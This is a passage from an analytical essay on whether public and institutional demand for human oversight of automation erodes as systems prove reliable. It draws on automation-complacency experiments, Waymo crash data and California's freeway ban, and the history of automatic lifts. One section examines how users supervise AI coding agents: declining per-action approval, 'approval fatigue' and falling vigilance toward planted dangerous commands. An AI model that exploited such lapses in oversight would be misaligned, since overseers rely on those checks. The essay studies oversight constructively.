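The form of the question also affects the answer. People don't have to give anything up when they rate a safeguard on its own or answer national polls on human control. Forced choices are closer to real policy, but they vary in what people must give up. The slider made participants give up accuracy to get explanations, but in the hiring experiment a system with a human could also have the lowest error rate. If reviewers add more errors than they remove, as they would if they read every file in the benefits office, people who knew this might want reviewers much less than the hiring results suggest.

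The results may also depend on the range of error rates that researchers choose. Bansak and Paulson used crime rates from 10 to 50 per cent, and going from the worst to the best raised the chance that people would choose a decision-maker by about 44 percentage points. Default rates ran only from 0 to 10 per cent, but had almost the same effect, about 43 points. Participants may have judged each figure against the others they saw. If so, cutting wrongful rejections from 0.3 to 0.1 per cent might influence job seekers as much as cutting them from 30 to 10. We therefore can't use these experiments to put a general figure on how much accuracy a human reviewer is worth.

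### An experiment that could decide the matter

A better experiment would include very low error rates, control what the human can do, and require people to give something up for human involvement. Researchers could recruit people applying for a small real grant and tell them how many qualified applicants out of every 10,000 the software wrongly rejects: 3,000, 1,000, 100, 10 or 0. In exchange for part of the grant or a longer wait, some applicants could choose to have a person correct a stated share of the errors, and others could choose to have a person listen to them and explain the decision without being able to change it.

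If people want human control only to correct errors, they should pay almost nothing for the powerless listener, and their offers for the reviewer should fall towards zero as errors disappear. If they value it for other reasons, they should still pay something for the reviewer when there are no errors to correct. That amount would be an estimate of *s*. Because many people won't believe that software never errs, the researchers should also ask participants what error rate they assumed.

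A second group would decide how much of a common fund to spend on reviewers for the applicants. Randomly assigning people to be applicants or onlookers would show whether the role changes what they want. Half of each group could learn the error rate from a written figure, and the other half by watching several hundred decisions, with any mistakes pointed out. This would show whether watching a system work well reduces demand for reviewers more than reading a statistic does.

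The results are evidence about erosion only if the price of human review is realistic. Suppose applicants would pay at most two minutes of a caseworker's wages for a human reviewer when the software made no errors. The performance-independent account would be right about their motives, but reading a file takes ten minutes, so they still wouldn't pay the full price of a review.

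## How people check a system that rarely fails

The caseworkers in the benefits office had stopped reading files properly well before the manager decided the reading was unnecessary. Psychologists have reproduced this kind of decline in the laboratory since the early 1990s, which makes it the best-documented step in the erosion argument. But they studied operators who had to supervise a machine alongside other work, whereas the erosion argument is about what people want from laws and institutions.

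### Trust that fits the machine

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that a person or machine will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. Trust calibration is how closely that attitude matches what the machine can do. Overtrust means expecting more of the machine than it can deliver, and distrust means expecting less. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills, by contrast, rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

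A person's trust in a machine can match its average reliability and still be badly wrong for part of its work. A caseworker who expects every recommendation from the benefits software to be right 99.5 per cent of the time is correct about its average, but overtrusts it on seasonal workers' claims, where it is wrong one time in three. The caseworker's trust lacks what Lee and See call specificity, which means trust in a particular function of the machine rather than in the whole machine.

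They also distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. Workload or time pressure can change how much people rely on a machine without changing how much they trust it. A caseworker with a long queue may approve files unread even though she doubts the software.

### Why checking declines

Paying attention takes effort, and checking a reliable system almost never leads to a useful correction. A caseworker reads a file in ten minutes and corrects half of the errors she sees. With the office's older, less accurate software, she made about one useful correction every three hours and twenty minutes. With the current software, she makes one every 67 hours. Skipping a file saves her ten minutes, and any harm falls on a claimant she will probably never meet.

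A reviewer who skips files also misses the errors that might persuade her to stop skipping. If she reads only one file in ten, she finds about a tenth as many errors, so the software appears to her to have improved.

Automation complacency of this kind differs from automation bias, which means following a machine's output instead of checking it or weighing other evidence. A complacent caseworker doesn't open the file, while one with automation bias might open it, see payslips that contradict the software's recommendation, and follow it anyway. More reading time would help with complacency but might not reduce automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, concludes from three case studies that organisations can reduce automation bias, but that mishaps can still happen, especially when people are under stress.

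### Experiments in simulated cockpits

In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (1992), Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues overloaded 24 adults with tasks in a simulated cockpit. Participants kept a target centred with a joystick and pumped fuel between tanks while a computer monitored four gauges. The gauges malfunctioned 16 times every ten minutes. The computer fixed the malfunctions it detected, and participants had to spot the others and press a key. They knew the computer wasn't completely reliable, but their instructions were to focus on the joystick and the fuel.

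For half of the participants, the computer's reliability stayed constant. In every ten-minute block, it caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions (87.5 per cent) for some of them and 9 (56.25 per cent) for the others. For the other half of the participants, it alternated between these two levels. The two groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but in every later block the constant-reliability group caught significantly fewer of the malfunctions the computer had missed. After the fourth block, the alternating-reliability group was catching more than 80 per cent of them, while the constant-reliability group's rate stayed low. For the last 20 minutes, the computer detected no malfunctions. The constant-reliability group then improved, but still caught fewer than the alternating-reliability group.

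In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported two experiments with 40 people, comparing those who monitored a computer of constant reliability with those who monitored one whose reliability varied. When people also had other tasks, a gap between the groups in detecting failures opened after about 20 minutes. When they only had to watch the gauges, they caught failures very efficiently whether or not reliability varied. So people could see the failures, but missed them because they had moved their attention to tasks that seemed to need it more.

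A result from 1992 complicates the erosion argument. Participants whose computer missed 7 of 16 malfunctions became about as complacent as those whose computer missed 2. People stopped looking when the computer performed consistently, and how well it performed made no significant difference. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that people judge a machine early and don't revise that judgement while it keeps behaving the same way. If so, overseers could become as complacent about a mediocre system as about an excellent one.

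But most real automation is much more reliable than 87.5 per cent. *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) reports two studies at more realistic levels, including a test of whether people would notice a single failure over three sessions. As reliability rose in this range, people trusted the system more and monitored it worse, and their monitoring declined further as they gained experience. They did worst when the displays were mentally demanding to check, which is a bad sign for human supervision of AI systems that do complicated work. Bailey's 2004 dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, also found that people who reported more trust in automation and used it more often were poorer monitors. This is a correlation, and those people may have been less watchful to begin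 with.

Drivers show a similar decline. Electronics360, an engineering news site, reported on an experiment in which 60 people sat in a simulated, partly automated car and watched for hazards it might miss. Their accuracy fell by 7 to 21 per cent over a 40-minute drive.

In *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), the human factors researcher Mica Endsley describes an "automation conundrum". As a system becomes more autonomous and reliable, its operators know less about what is going on and are less likely to be able to take over when needed. Improvements that make failures rarer therefore also make human overseers worse at handling those that remain. Researchers still argue about how general the pattern is. Skraaning and Jamieson failed to find it in one study, and a defender of the idea replied that their methods were too limited to be evidence against it.

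### When checking less is reasonable

Someone who watches a reliable machine less closely may be using their attention well. Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey tested this in *Operators’ Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems* (2012), with 65 engineering students and a newer version of the cockpit simulation. An alarm helped most of the students monitor the gauges, and it caught between 69 and 94 per cent of malfunctions, depending on the group. The researchers tracked the students' eyes and measured how well the student and the alarm performed together, which most earlier studies had not done.

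Students with the least reliable alarm spotted 75 per cent of the malfunctions it missed, and students with the most reliable one spotted 51 per cent. The differences between groups were not statistically significant, though the pattern is consistent with complacency. The most reliable alarm left very little to measure, because the 13 students who used it faced only 39 missed malfunctions between them, of which they caught 20.

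The alarm and the student both missed about 8 per cent of all malfunctions when the alarm was weakest, and about 3 per cent when it was strongest. The students' vigilance may have fallen by a third, but the alarm's improvement more than made up for it. Onnasch and colleagues also cite Wickens and Dixon's 2007 review of 22 studies, which found that people working with automation did better as it became more reliable. Below about 70 per cent reliability, they did worse with it than without it.

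The students did not trust the alarm too much either. Those with the most reliable one put its reliability at 87 per cent, when it was 94, and still missed half of its failures. Correcting people's beliefs about a system's reliability may therefore not be enough to make them watch it properly.

These findings give an operator good grounds to relax, provided that all failures are about equally serious. In the simulation, a missed gauge reset itself after ten seconds. If one failure in a thousand would sink a ship, the average outcome is little help in judging whether the crew was right to stop watching.

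### How people supervise an AI agent

Most of these experiments used beginners who spent at most a few hours with a machine. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers people who have used an AI agent hundreds of times. The company analysed millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026, including sessions with Claude Code, which then still asked for manual approval by default.

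Users with fewer than 50 sessions ran about 20 per cent of them on full automatic approval, without approving individual actions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often while it was working. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted it in 5 per cent of turns (a turn runs from the user's instruction until the agent stops), and more experienced users interrupted it in about 9 per cent.

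Anthropic thinks experienced users still oversee the agent, but in a different way. Beginners approve every step, so they rarely have reason to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong, and they may be better at telling when it does. Data from the company's own staff give some support to the idea that fewer interventions can be harmless. Between August and December 2025, staff interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

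*AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a news report on the study in The Decoder, reads the same figures less favourably, stressing that experienced users grant much more freedom without intervening much more often. Even experienced users left about 91 per cent of turns uninterrupted. Beginners also intervene when they refuse a request, so some of the rise in interruptions probably just replaces refusals.

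Many interruptions have little to do with safety. When Anthropic sorted 500,000 of them by reason, it found that users were most often supplying missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent). In 17 per cent, Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much, and in 7 per cent the user had received enough help to carry on alone. Someone who stops an agent because it is slow is paying attention to it, but might not notice that it has deleted the wrong file.

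Anthropic counted how often users interrupted the agent but not how many harmful actions they stopped, so researchers can't use the count to choose between the two readings. The company's later test with planted dangerous commands is more direct evidence about approvals, and people's vigilance fell over a session. Anthropic didn't test whether someone watching a running agent would do better.

We also can't be sure that Claude's good performance caused the change. Anthropic points out that the shift towards automatic approval is gradual, as it would be if trust were growing. It would also be gradual if people were growing tired of clicking, which Anthropic has elsewhere called "approval fatigue". The users with 750 sessions had all signed up after 19 September 2025, so they must have averaged about five sessions a day, and such keen users may have been more willing to delegate from the start.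 They may also have taken on harder tasks, which need more interruptions.

Software is unusually easy to supervise because a programmer can run the code and see whether it works. In law or medicine, checking the work can take as much expertise as doing it. Anthropic expects that trust may grow more slowly in those fields. Experienced users might also find it harder to know when to interrupt the AI.

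The company also has data on other agents built on its models. People were involved in some way in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67 per cent on the most complex tasks, where mistakes are hardest to see. Both figures are probably too high, because the AI that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

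### Judging AI by what people find hard

People also need some idea of where a system is likely to fail, so that they can check there. This is fairly easy to guess with other people, because someone who can do calculus, for example, can almost certainly do long division. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people reason the same way about machines, and whether doing so misleads them.

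In one study, ChatGPT 3.5, a model already well behind the best at the time, got 82 per cent of 414 maths problems from an international school test right, compared with 67 per cent for the average person. Its success was unrelated to how hard people found a problem. Yet another 911 people, asked to predict its performance, expected it to do worse on the problems that people find hard. This link was about half as strong as in predictions about a human. Seeing the AI solve a hard problem raised people's expectations more than seeing it solve an easy one, and seeing it fail at an easy problem lowered them more than seeing it fail at a hard one.

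In a second experiment, 117 people made 60 decisions about whether to give a problem to a human or the AI, and saw after each one whether their choice had succeeded. Dreyfuss and Raux had selected the problems so that humans did better on the easy set (78 per cent right, against 66 for the AI) and the AI did much better on the hard set (66 per cent, against 23 for humans). The best policy was to give the easy problems to humans and the hard ones to the AI, which would get 72 per cent right on average, compared with 66 per cent for using the AI for everything.

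Even after 60 rounds of feedback, 34 per cent of participants used the AI for everything when it had a name and a typewriter effect like a chatbot's. Only 15 per cent did when the researchers presented it as a neutral "black box". Those in the chatbot group who used it for everything gave it work that humans did better, apparently because it had been so good at the hard problems.

Visible competence can mislead people this way even if they never become bored or inattentive. Someone who has read that an AI proved a famous theorem may assume it can handle a seasonal worker's payslips. Current models are much stronger than ChatGPT 3.5 and fail in different places, but the experiment is about how people reason, which has probably changed less.

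The same habit can also make people judge a system too harshly. Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 current or expecting parents some useless answers from a parenting chatbot that was highly accurate overall. Some parents saw mistakes a person might make, such as answering a question about which brand of car seat to buy with advice on where to install it. Others saw stranger mistakes. The answers were equally useless, but the strange ones reduced trust more. Of the parents who saw the strange ones, 39 per cent chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49 per cent of the others.

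The errors that alarm people most don't necessarily matter most. If benefits software addressed a claimant by an absurd name, newspapers would mock it and there might be an inquiry. A plausible refusal that uses the wrong income figure does far more harm, but is much less likely to make anyone ask for a caseworker.

### Losing the skill to check

People who stop doing a task may also get worse at it. The best-known recent evidence is a 2025 study of colonoscopy by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four centres in Poland had introduced AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen, but their doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared those examinations with ones from the three months before the centres introduced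 the AI.

Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. Afterwards, when working without the AI, they found one in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so it would be worrying if a few months with an AI had been enough to make them worse.

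The AI may not have caused the fall in detection. The study was observational and had no comparison group of centres that never introduced the software, so anything else that changed in those months could have affected the results. The number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may look less carefully. Even with the AI's help, the doctors found adenomas in only about 25 per cent of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it earlier. Since the software is supposed to increase detection, this suggests that the workload or the mix of patients contributed to the fall.

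AI could also have caused it without any loss of skill. Doctors used to a machine pointing at growths might search the screen less actively when the machine is off, even if they could still recognise a growth. That would be closer to complacency, and a reminder or a week of practice might cure it. Following the same doctors for longer, with some working entirely without AI, would help separate these explanations.

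If the effect is real, it seriously weakens oversight, because a doctor who detects less on her own is less able to notice what the AI has missed. Any later comparison would then correctly show that the human check adds little. The hospital could remove the check on good evidence, even though the check added more before the AI weakened doctors' skills.

### From operators to citizens

None of this yet shows that political support for oversight is eroding, because an operator who stops checking may still support the rule that requires a check. A caseworker who skims files may especially want the rule, because she knows how easily she skims or because her job depends on it. The Teamsters campaign for human safety operators in driverless vehicles, and their argument doesn't depend on how alert those operators would be after 40 minutes.

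The simulator studies measured key presses, eye movements and trust, but not participants' views on a law requiring a second pilot. Anthropic's usage data have a similar limit. A programmer who turns on automatic approval for her own work might still want a human to approve what an AI agent does at her bank.

The closest available evidence suggests that people can rely on AI and still support oversight of it. Most participants in Sele and Chugunova's experiment wanted humans to monitor important algorithms, even though they usually preferred the algorithm's estimates, and most frequent AI users in Navigator Research's poll wanted more regulation. But neither study followed the same people as they came to rely on a system, so a gradual loss of support could have gone unnoticed. A company could test for this by asking its users, after 10 sessions and again after 750, whether the law should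 require human approval for AI agents in hospitals or banks. It could then compare changes in their answers with changes in their own checking.

Citizens may behave differently from operators, who stop checking because each check takes time. A voter can support human review of benefits claims without reading any files. The closest equivalent for a voter is attention to politics, where AI competes with inflation and crime much as the gauges competed with the joystick for operators' attention. This is only an analogy, and the simulator results are not evidence about elections.

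A more plausible link is through the institutions that make the rules, because they see what operators do and draw conclusions from it. In its February study, for example, Anthropic found that experienced users move away from approving individual actions, and it advised policymakers against requiring approval of every action, which it said would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". In August it changed Claude Code's default settings. The advice may well be sound, and Anthropic does want people to remain able to monitor and intervene. But it also sells the agent, and it used programmers' behaviour to argue about rules that would protect other people too.

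If the caseworkers read all 10,000 files carefully, they would change about 125 decisions a month, counting both the errors they corrected and the correct decisions they wrongly changed. If they read only one file in ten, they would change about 12. A manager who saw only the lower number could not tell whether the software had improved or the staff had stopped reading most of the files.

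## Robotaxis, where opposition fell and regulators still stepped in

Unlike benefits software, which most people never see at work, robotaxis operate in public view. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has offered driverless rides in San Francisco since 2022, so voters there have had years to judge its cars. That makes the city the closest thing to a natural test of whether good performance changes what voters want. Opposition to the cars fell steeply, but California's regulators kept tightening their control, and in November 2026 they barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways.

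### How safe the cars are

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crash rate with the estimated rate for all human drivers on similar streets in the same areas. It reports 95 per cent fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death (about 3 instead of about 58) and 82 per cent fewer that caused any injury.

An independent study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), found a smaller but still large advantage. It examined about 50 million driverless miles in four cities from 2021 to 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body. Robotaxi companies had to report even trivial scrapes, so the researchers read each report and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 1.28 of these per million miles, 68 per cent fewer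 than the 4.06 for human drivers. In San Francisco, the difference was only 35 per cent, though it was much larger for crashes that injured someone.

Critics object to comparing robotaxis with the average human driver. As Teoh and colleagues point out, that average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so beating it doesn't show that a robotaxi is as safe as a careful driver. Professional drivers might be a fairer standard. A report by Impact NYC found that Waymo had fewer injury crashes than New York's for-hire fleet but a significantly higher rate of serious ones. Miller (2026), in the newsletter Changing Lanes, says that finding is wrong. By Waymo's count, it has had only about three serious crashes, so one or two more would noticeably change any comparison of serious crash rates.

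Another objection is that robotaxis often drive with nobody inside to hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared crashes involving driverless cars from several companies with crashes involving human drivers. Someone was injured in 28 per cent of the driverless crashes and 66 per cent of the human ones. When the driverless car had a passenger, the figure was 44 per cent, so empty cars accounted for about 42 per cent of the gap. These figures measure how bad crashes are, not how often they happen. Empty cars also can't explain why Waymo reports 82 per cent fewer crashes in which an airbag went off, since its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside.

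Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, has criticised Waymo because about 80 per cent of its crashes are rear-end impacts, compared with about 30 per cent for human drivers. But that share can be high because other kinds of crash have become rare. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 per cent less often per mile than human drivers.

The evidence on deaths is much weaker. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 0.022 per million miles. At that rate, we would expect 1.1 fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles, with a one-in-three chance of none (*e*⁻¹·¹ ≈ 0.33). Waymo had none, but by the rule of three, that record is compatible with a fatal crash rate as high as 0.06 per million miles, nearly three times the human rate. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has long studied self-driving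 cars, estimated in The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* that Waymo would need a billion miles to settle the question, and Waymo agrees that it doesn't yet have enough.

Crash statistics also leave out harm that doesn't involve a collision. Hawkins's *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* describes a Waymo car that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, in March 2026. Federal crash data rarely capture delays like that. Neither Waymo's comparison nor the IIHS study covers freeways, where the regulators intervened.

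### What San Francisco's voters think

In September 2023, 44 per cent of San Francisco voters supported allowing fully driverless cars to carry passengers on the city's roads, and 51 per cent were opposed. By July 2025, support had risen to 67 per cent and opposition had fallen to 29, according to GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025). Strong opposition fell from 35 to 16 per cent. GrowSF is an advocacy group and could choose which results to publish, but the question was neutral, and a polling firm interviewed 802 voters for the later survey. A change of more than 20 points is far too large to be sampling error.

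When the pollsters asked supporters to explain their view in their own words, 30 per cent said the cars were safer than human drivers, 16 per cent said they were safer than ride-shares, and 18 per cent called the service dependable or efficient. These answers fit the idea that seeing the cars drive well won people over. But residents could not have seen the difference in crash rates between Waymo and human drivers for themselves, because it was less than one crash per million miles in the IIHS data for San Francisco. They could have noticed that the cars obeyed speed limits and stopped for pedestrians, or read the company's figures.

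A 2026 poll of 1,077 registered voters for the *San Francisco Chronicle* found that 42 per cent considered self-driving cars a good thing, 18 per cent considered them a bad thing, and 39 per cent had mixed feelings, according to the newspaper's report as republished in the trade magazine *Mass Transit*. The 42 per cent isn't directly comparable with the 67 per cent support in the earlier poll, which used a different question and didn't offer a middle answer. People with mixed feelings about robotaxis can still think the city should allow them.

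### Other reasons opinion could have changed

By 2025, the city's voters were also judging a different set of companies. In October 2023, a few weeks after GrowSF's first poll, a car from Waymo's rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. A California Assembly document records that Cruise lost its permits to run a driverless service and to test without a human operator. Some of the later support may therefore have come from regulators removing the company that had frightened people, in which case oversight helped create the public confidence that could later make oversight seem unnecessary.

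Local politics is another possible explanation, but it can't explain much of the change. An electorate that became more moderate would look more favourable even if nobody had changed their mind about the cars. In the *Chronicle* poll, 54 per cent of moderates thought self-driving cars were good and 10 per cent thought they were bad, while progressives split 25 to 30. But even if every voter had gone from progressive to moderate, those figures imply that opposition would have fallen by only 20 points, and in GrowSF's polls it fell by 22. This is a rough check, because the two polls asked different questions.

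Most Americans have had much less chance to watch these cars, and they are much warier. In a February 2026 Pew survey of 5,119 adults, 71 per cent said they would be uncomfortable riding in one, including 43 per cent who would be "not at all" comfortable (Bishop 2026, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*). Among people who had taken a driverless ride, 40 per cent would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, compared with 5 per cent of people who hadn't.

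Self-selection, rather than the ride itself, could explain the whole gap in comfort between riders and non-riders. About 7 per cent of adults were very comfortable with driverless cars. Pew's figures imply that nearly a third of that group had taken a ride, compared with about 3 per cent of everybody else. We would expect this pattern if the people who booked rides already liked the idea. The San Francisco polls are better evidence on this point, because they sampled voters whether or not they had used the service.

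AAA, the American motoring organisation, has repeatedly asked drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car. The share who said yes rose from 63 per cent in late 2017 to 73 per cent in April 2018, after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. It fell to about 54 per cent by 2021, rose to 68 per cent in 2023 and fell to 61 per cent in 2025. The 2018 jump suggests that a visible failure can quickly undo trust, though by 2021 fear was below its level before the crash.

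The AAA series also allows a comparison between places where people could and couldn't see the cars working well. Between 2023 and 2025, fear of riding in the cars fell by 7 points nationally, while opposition to them fell by 22 points in San Francisco. The comparison is rough because being afraid to ride in a car is different from wanting to ban it, and San Francisco is an unusual city. But it supports the view that watching the cars helped reduce opposition.

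### The freeway ban

Waymo began carrying the public on freeways in November 2025. That month, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) also greatly enlarged the area where the company could operate (CBS News, *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*). At that point, the regulator seemed to be easing its limits as voters' opposition fell.

On 18 May 2026, Waymo cars drove into active construction zones on freeways. According to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the company paused its freeway rides and filed a federal recall report in June that described more than a dozen entries into closed work zones. Waymo resumed the rides later in the year. On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past California Highway Patrol vehicles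 that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and a video of the encounter spread widely.

The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways on 11 November. The department found "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones where people were working, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* adds that restrictions and corrective measures had followed incidents in May, but more incidents occurred in November. Waymo replied that the Route 101 incidents had involved no injuries or collisions.

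The DMV could act this quickly because a company needs its permission to put driverless cars on public roads. CPUC (2026), a letter from the California Public Utilities Commission, which also has to approve robotaxi services, explains the procedure. The company applies for a permit and specifies the conditions in which its cars are designed to drive. The DMV issues the permit only if it is satisfied that the cars pose no unreasonable risk of an accident, injury or death. In November, it changed Waymo's permit to exclude freeways, and it didn't need a crash, a court victory or a new law to do so.

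The permit also puts the burden of proof on Waymo, which must show that its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions before freeway service can resume (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Until then, Waymo plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car, so the ban has put a human back in the vehicle on the roads where the software had failed. Driverless rides continue on ordinary streets. Waymo also suspended its freeway rides in other states, where the DMV has no authority.

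This is hard to reconcile with the idea that governments act only after a disaster. Cappelen and colleagues allowed that a near-accident might be enough to build support for restraint, and here a series of them was enough for a regulator to act alone. After the IIHS study came out, Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state road-safety offices, told Smart Cities Dive that people should judge these technologies by data from millions of miles, not by "a single viral video". That is sensible advice, but the millions of miles in the study included no freeway driving. The best available evidence on freeways was a series of similar failures that the company had already tried to fix, so the case for acting didn't depend on one video.

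The DMV had also strengthened its general powers that spring. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes tougher safety criteria for permits, broader data reporting, and standards for the staff who assist the cars remotely. Local emergency officials can now order driverless cars out of an area, and the DMV may restrict or suspend a company's permit if its cars don't comply. The same rules allowed driverless trucks, so California was permitting more automation while supervising it more closely.

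*Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (Murga, 2026) reports that transport officials in San Diego called for more local control after the freeway ban and an incident at one of the city's trolley stations.

### Organised drivers

Unions have kept pressing for limits on robotaxis even as opposition among San Francisco's voters has fallen. According to Mass Transit, much of the lobbying for tighter limits comes from unions that represent ride-hail drivers. Massachusetts dropped a provision on driverless vehicles under union pressure, and a proposal in Minneapolis would require a human in the car. A bill on driverless vehicles has stalled in Illinois.

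Requiring a person in every car would serve both safety and jobs. An attentive driver would probably have noticed the closure on Route 101 and steered away from it. But federal investigators found that the safety operator behind the wheel of the Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 had been looking at her phone. As the cockpit experiments showed, the longer a car drives without trouble, the more likely its operator is to stop watching. The effect on jobs is more certain, because the rule creates one in each car whether or not the operator pays attention.

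The conditions for ending a human-driver requirement can help show whether it is meant to protect safety or jobs. California requires a safety driver only for the first stage of testing. Fredly (2026), in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*, reports that ordinary cars must complete 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before a company can apply to offer a service. That makes sense as a safety measure. The Massachusetts bill that the Teamsters backed would effectively rule out driverless rides however well the cars performed, which makes more sense as protection for drivers' livelihoods.

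By that standard, the union campaign in Massachusetts seems to be mainly about jobs, though its supporters may sincerely believe the cars are dangerous. The Minneapolis proposal would also protect jobs, and whether it would improve safety depends on how well the person in the car could stay alert. The stalled Illinois bill is weaker evidence of either motive, because bills stall for many reasons.

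A good safety record doesn't weaken demand for oversight that is based on protecting jobs, as the Minnesota truck driver's fears showed. But this demand may do little to protect everyone else. A union might drop its opposition in exchange for retraining money or guaranteed jobs, and that wouldn't make construction workers on the freeway any safer.

### Does this count as erosion?

San Francisco voters became less inclined to keep driverless cars off the streets, but progressives remained more sceptical than other voters, and the unions and the DMV didn't lose interest. Neither local poll measured support for the state inspecting the cars, collecting data on them or restricting them when they fail. A voter could support Waymo's service because the DMV is watching it. To measure support for oversight, a pollster could ask San Franciscans whether they approve of the freeway ban, then check whether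 regular passengers approve of it less than other people do.

Opposition probably fell partly because people saw robotaxis perform well. Supporters mentioned safety and reliability, and opinion changed more in San Francisco than nationally. But Cruise also disappeared, so it is impossible to say how much of the fall was due to good performance.

The case fails the test for erosion more clearly on preventable harm. Human drivers would have avoided some entries into construction zones, but they would also have caused crashes that the software avoids. Waymo's cars drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. At the average rates Waymo gives for ordinary streets, they would have had about 67 injury crashes over that distance, compared with about 377 for human drivers. Even if Waymo greatly overestimates its advantage, the human driver that voters stopped insisting on would probably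 have done more harm than good. The freeway ban addresses the remaining harm, and there is no sign that voters wanted the DMV to give up the power to impose it.

That could change, because the DMV answers to an elected governor, and a company with millions of satisfied passengers would have a strong position in any dispute over its permit. Regulators also sometimes lack the information they need. IIHS president David Harkey said in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the federal data aren't good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion. Waymo publishes the number of miles its cars drive, but other companies don't have to, so nobody can calculate their crash rates.

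Robotaxis are also unusually easy to oversee, because many of their failures happen in public. When three robotaxis drove into a closed section of Route 101 where people were working, a passing driver could film the encounter with the Highway Patrol. Outsiders can't observe the benefits office's wrongful refusals in this way.

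## Earlier automation, from lifts and cockpits to courts and benefits

Robotaxis have carried the public for too few years to show whether demand for oversight survives decades of good service, but older kinds of automation have longer histories. Lifts lost their operators, and airliners went from three cockpit crew to two. British courts stopped asking for proof that computers worked, and benefit agencies in Australia and the Netherlands used software to identify people who might owe money. The results ranged from harmless to disastrous, and how well the technology worked explains only part of the difference.

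### Why people got into lifts without an operator

In the first half of the twentieth century, large buildings usually employed people to drive their lifts. According to MOAH, an American museum, the operator pushed a handle forward to go down, pulled it back to go up, and had to stop the car level with the floor, which took some skill.

A 1945 strike by New York's lift operators may have given owners a reason to invest in automatic lifts, but the job lasted for years afterwards. Operators were still common at the start of the 1950s, according to MOAH, and had largely vanished only a decade later. The Empire State Building still employed 100 of them in the early 1960s. In the popular account, passengers were too nervous to ride alone until the strike. Gizmodo reports that the strike kept 1.5 million office workers from their jobs and cost the city $100 million in lost taxes, but its claim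 that automatic lifts then eliminated the job for good doesn't fit these dates.

Some passengers were afraid of lifts without operators. Lee Gray, who has studied the history of lifts, describes people who stepped in, saw no operator and stepped back out to look for one. Henn (2015), reporting for the American broadcaster NPR, dates the automatic lift to around 1900 and says the public took more than 50 years to become comfortable with it.

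But fear doesn't explain the whole delay, because for much of that time automatic lifts weren't good enough for a busy building. The first ones served private houses and small apartment blocks, according to Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators*. One early push-button design could carry only one passenger or group at a time, and engineers didn't work out how to stop fast lifts level with the floor until the early 1920s. Some owners of busy buildings then installed what Elevator World calls "dual control" lifts, which an operator drove during the morning, noon and evening rush and which ran automatically when traffic was light. These owners automated the easy hours first, much as the fact-checking experiment got its best results by leaving the AI the cases it was confident about.

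Passengers also got some control. Henn describes a telephone, a recorded voice that gave instructions, and a big red stop button, which let any passenger do what only the operator could do before. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people accept an imperfect algorithm more readily if they can adjust it even slightly, which may help explain why this control was reassuring. Designers also considered people outside the lift. Elevator World's *1950s Innovations in Elevator Cab Design* describes a 1953 patent application for a signal to warn those waiting that passengers were about to get out. In some New York apartment blocks in the 1960s, doormen watched the lifts on screens in the lobby, and one told a reporter how he had spotted a stranger and thrown him out.

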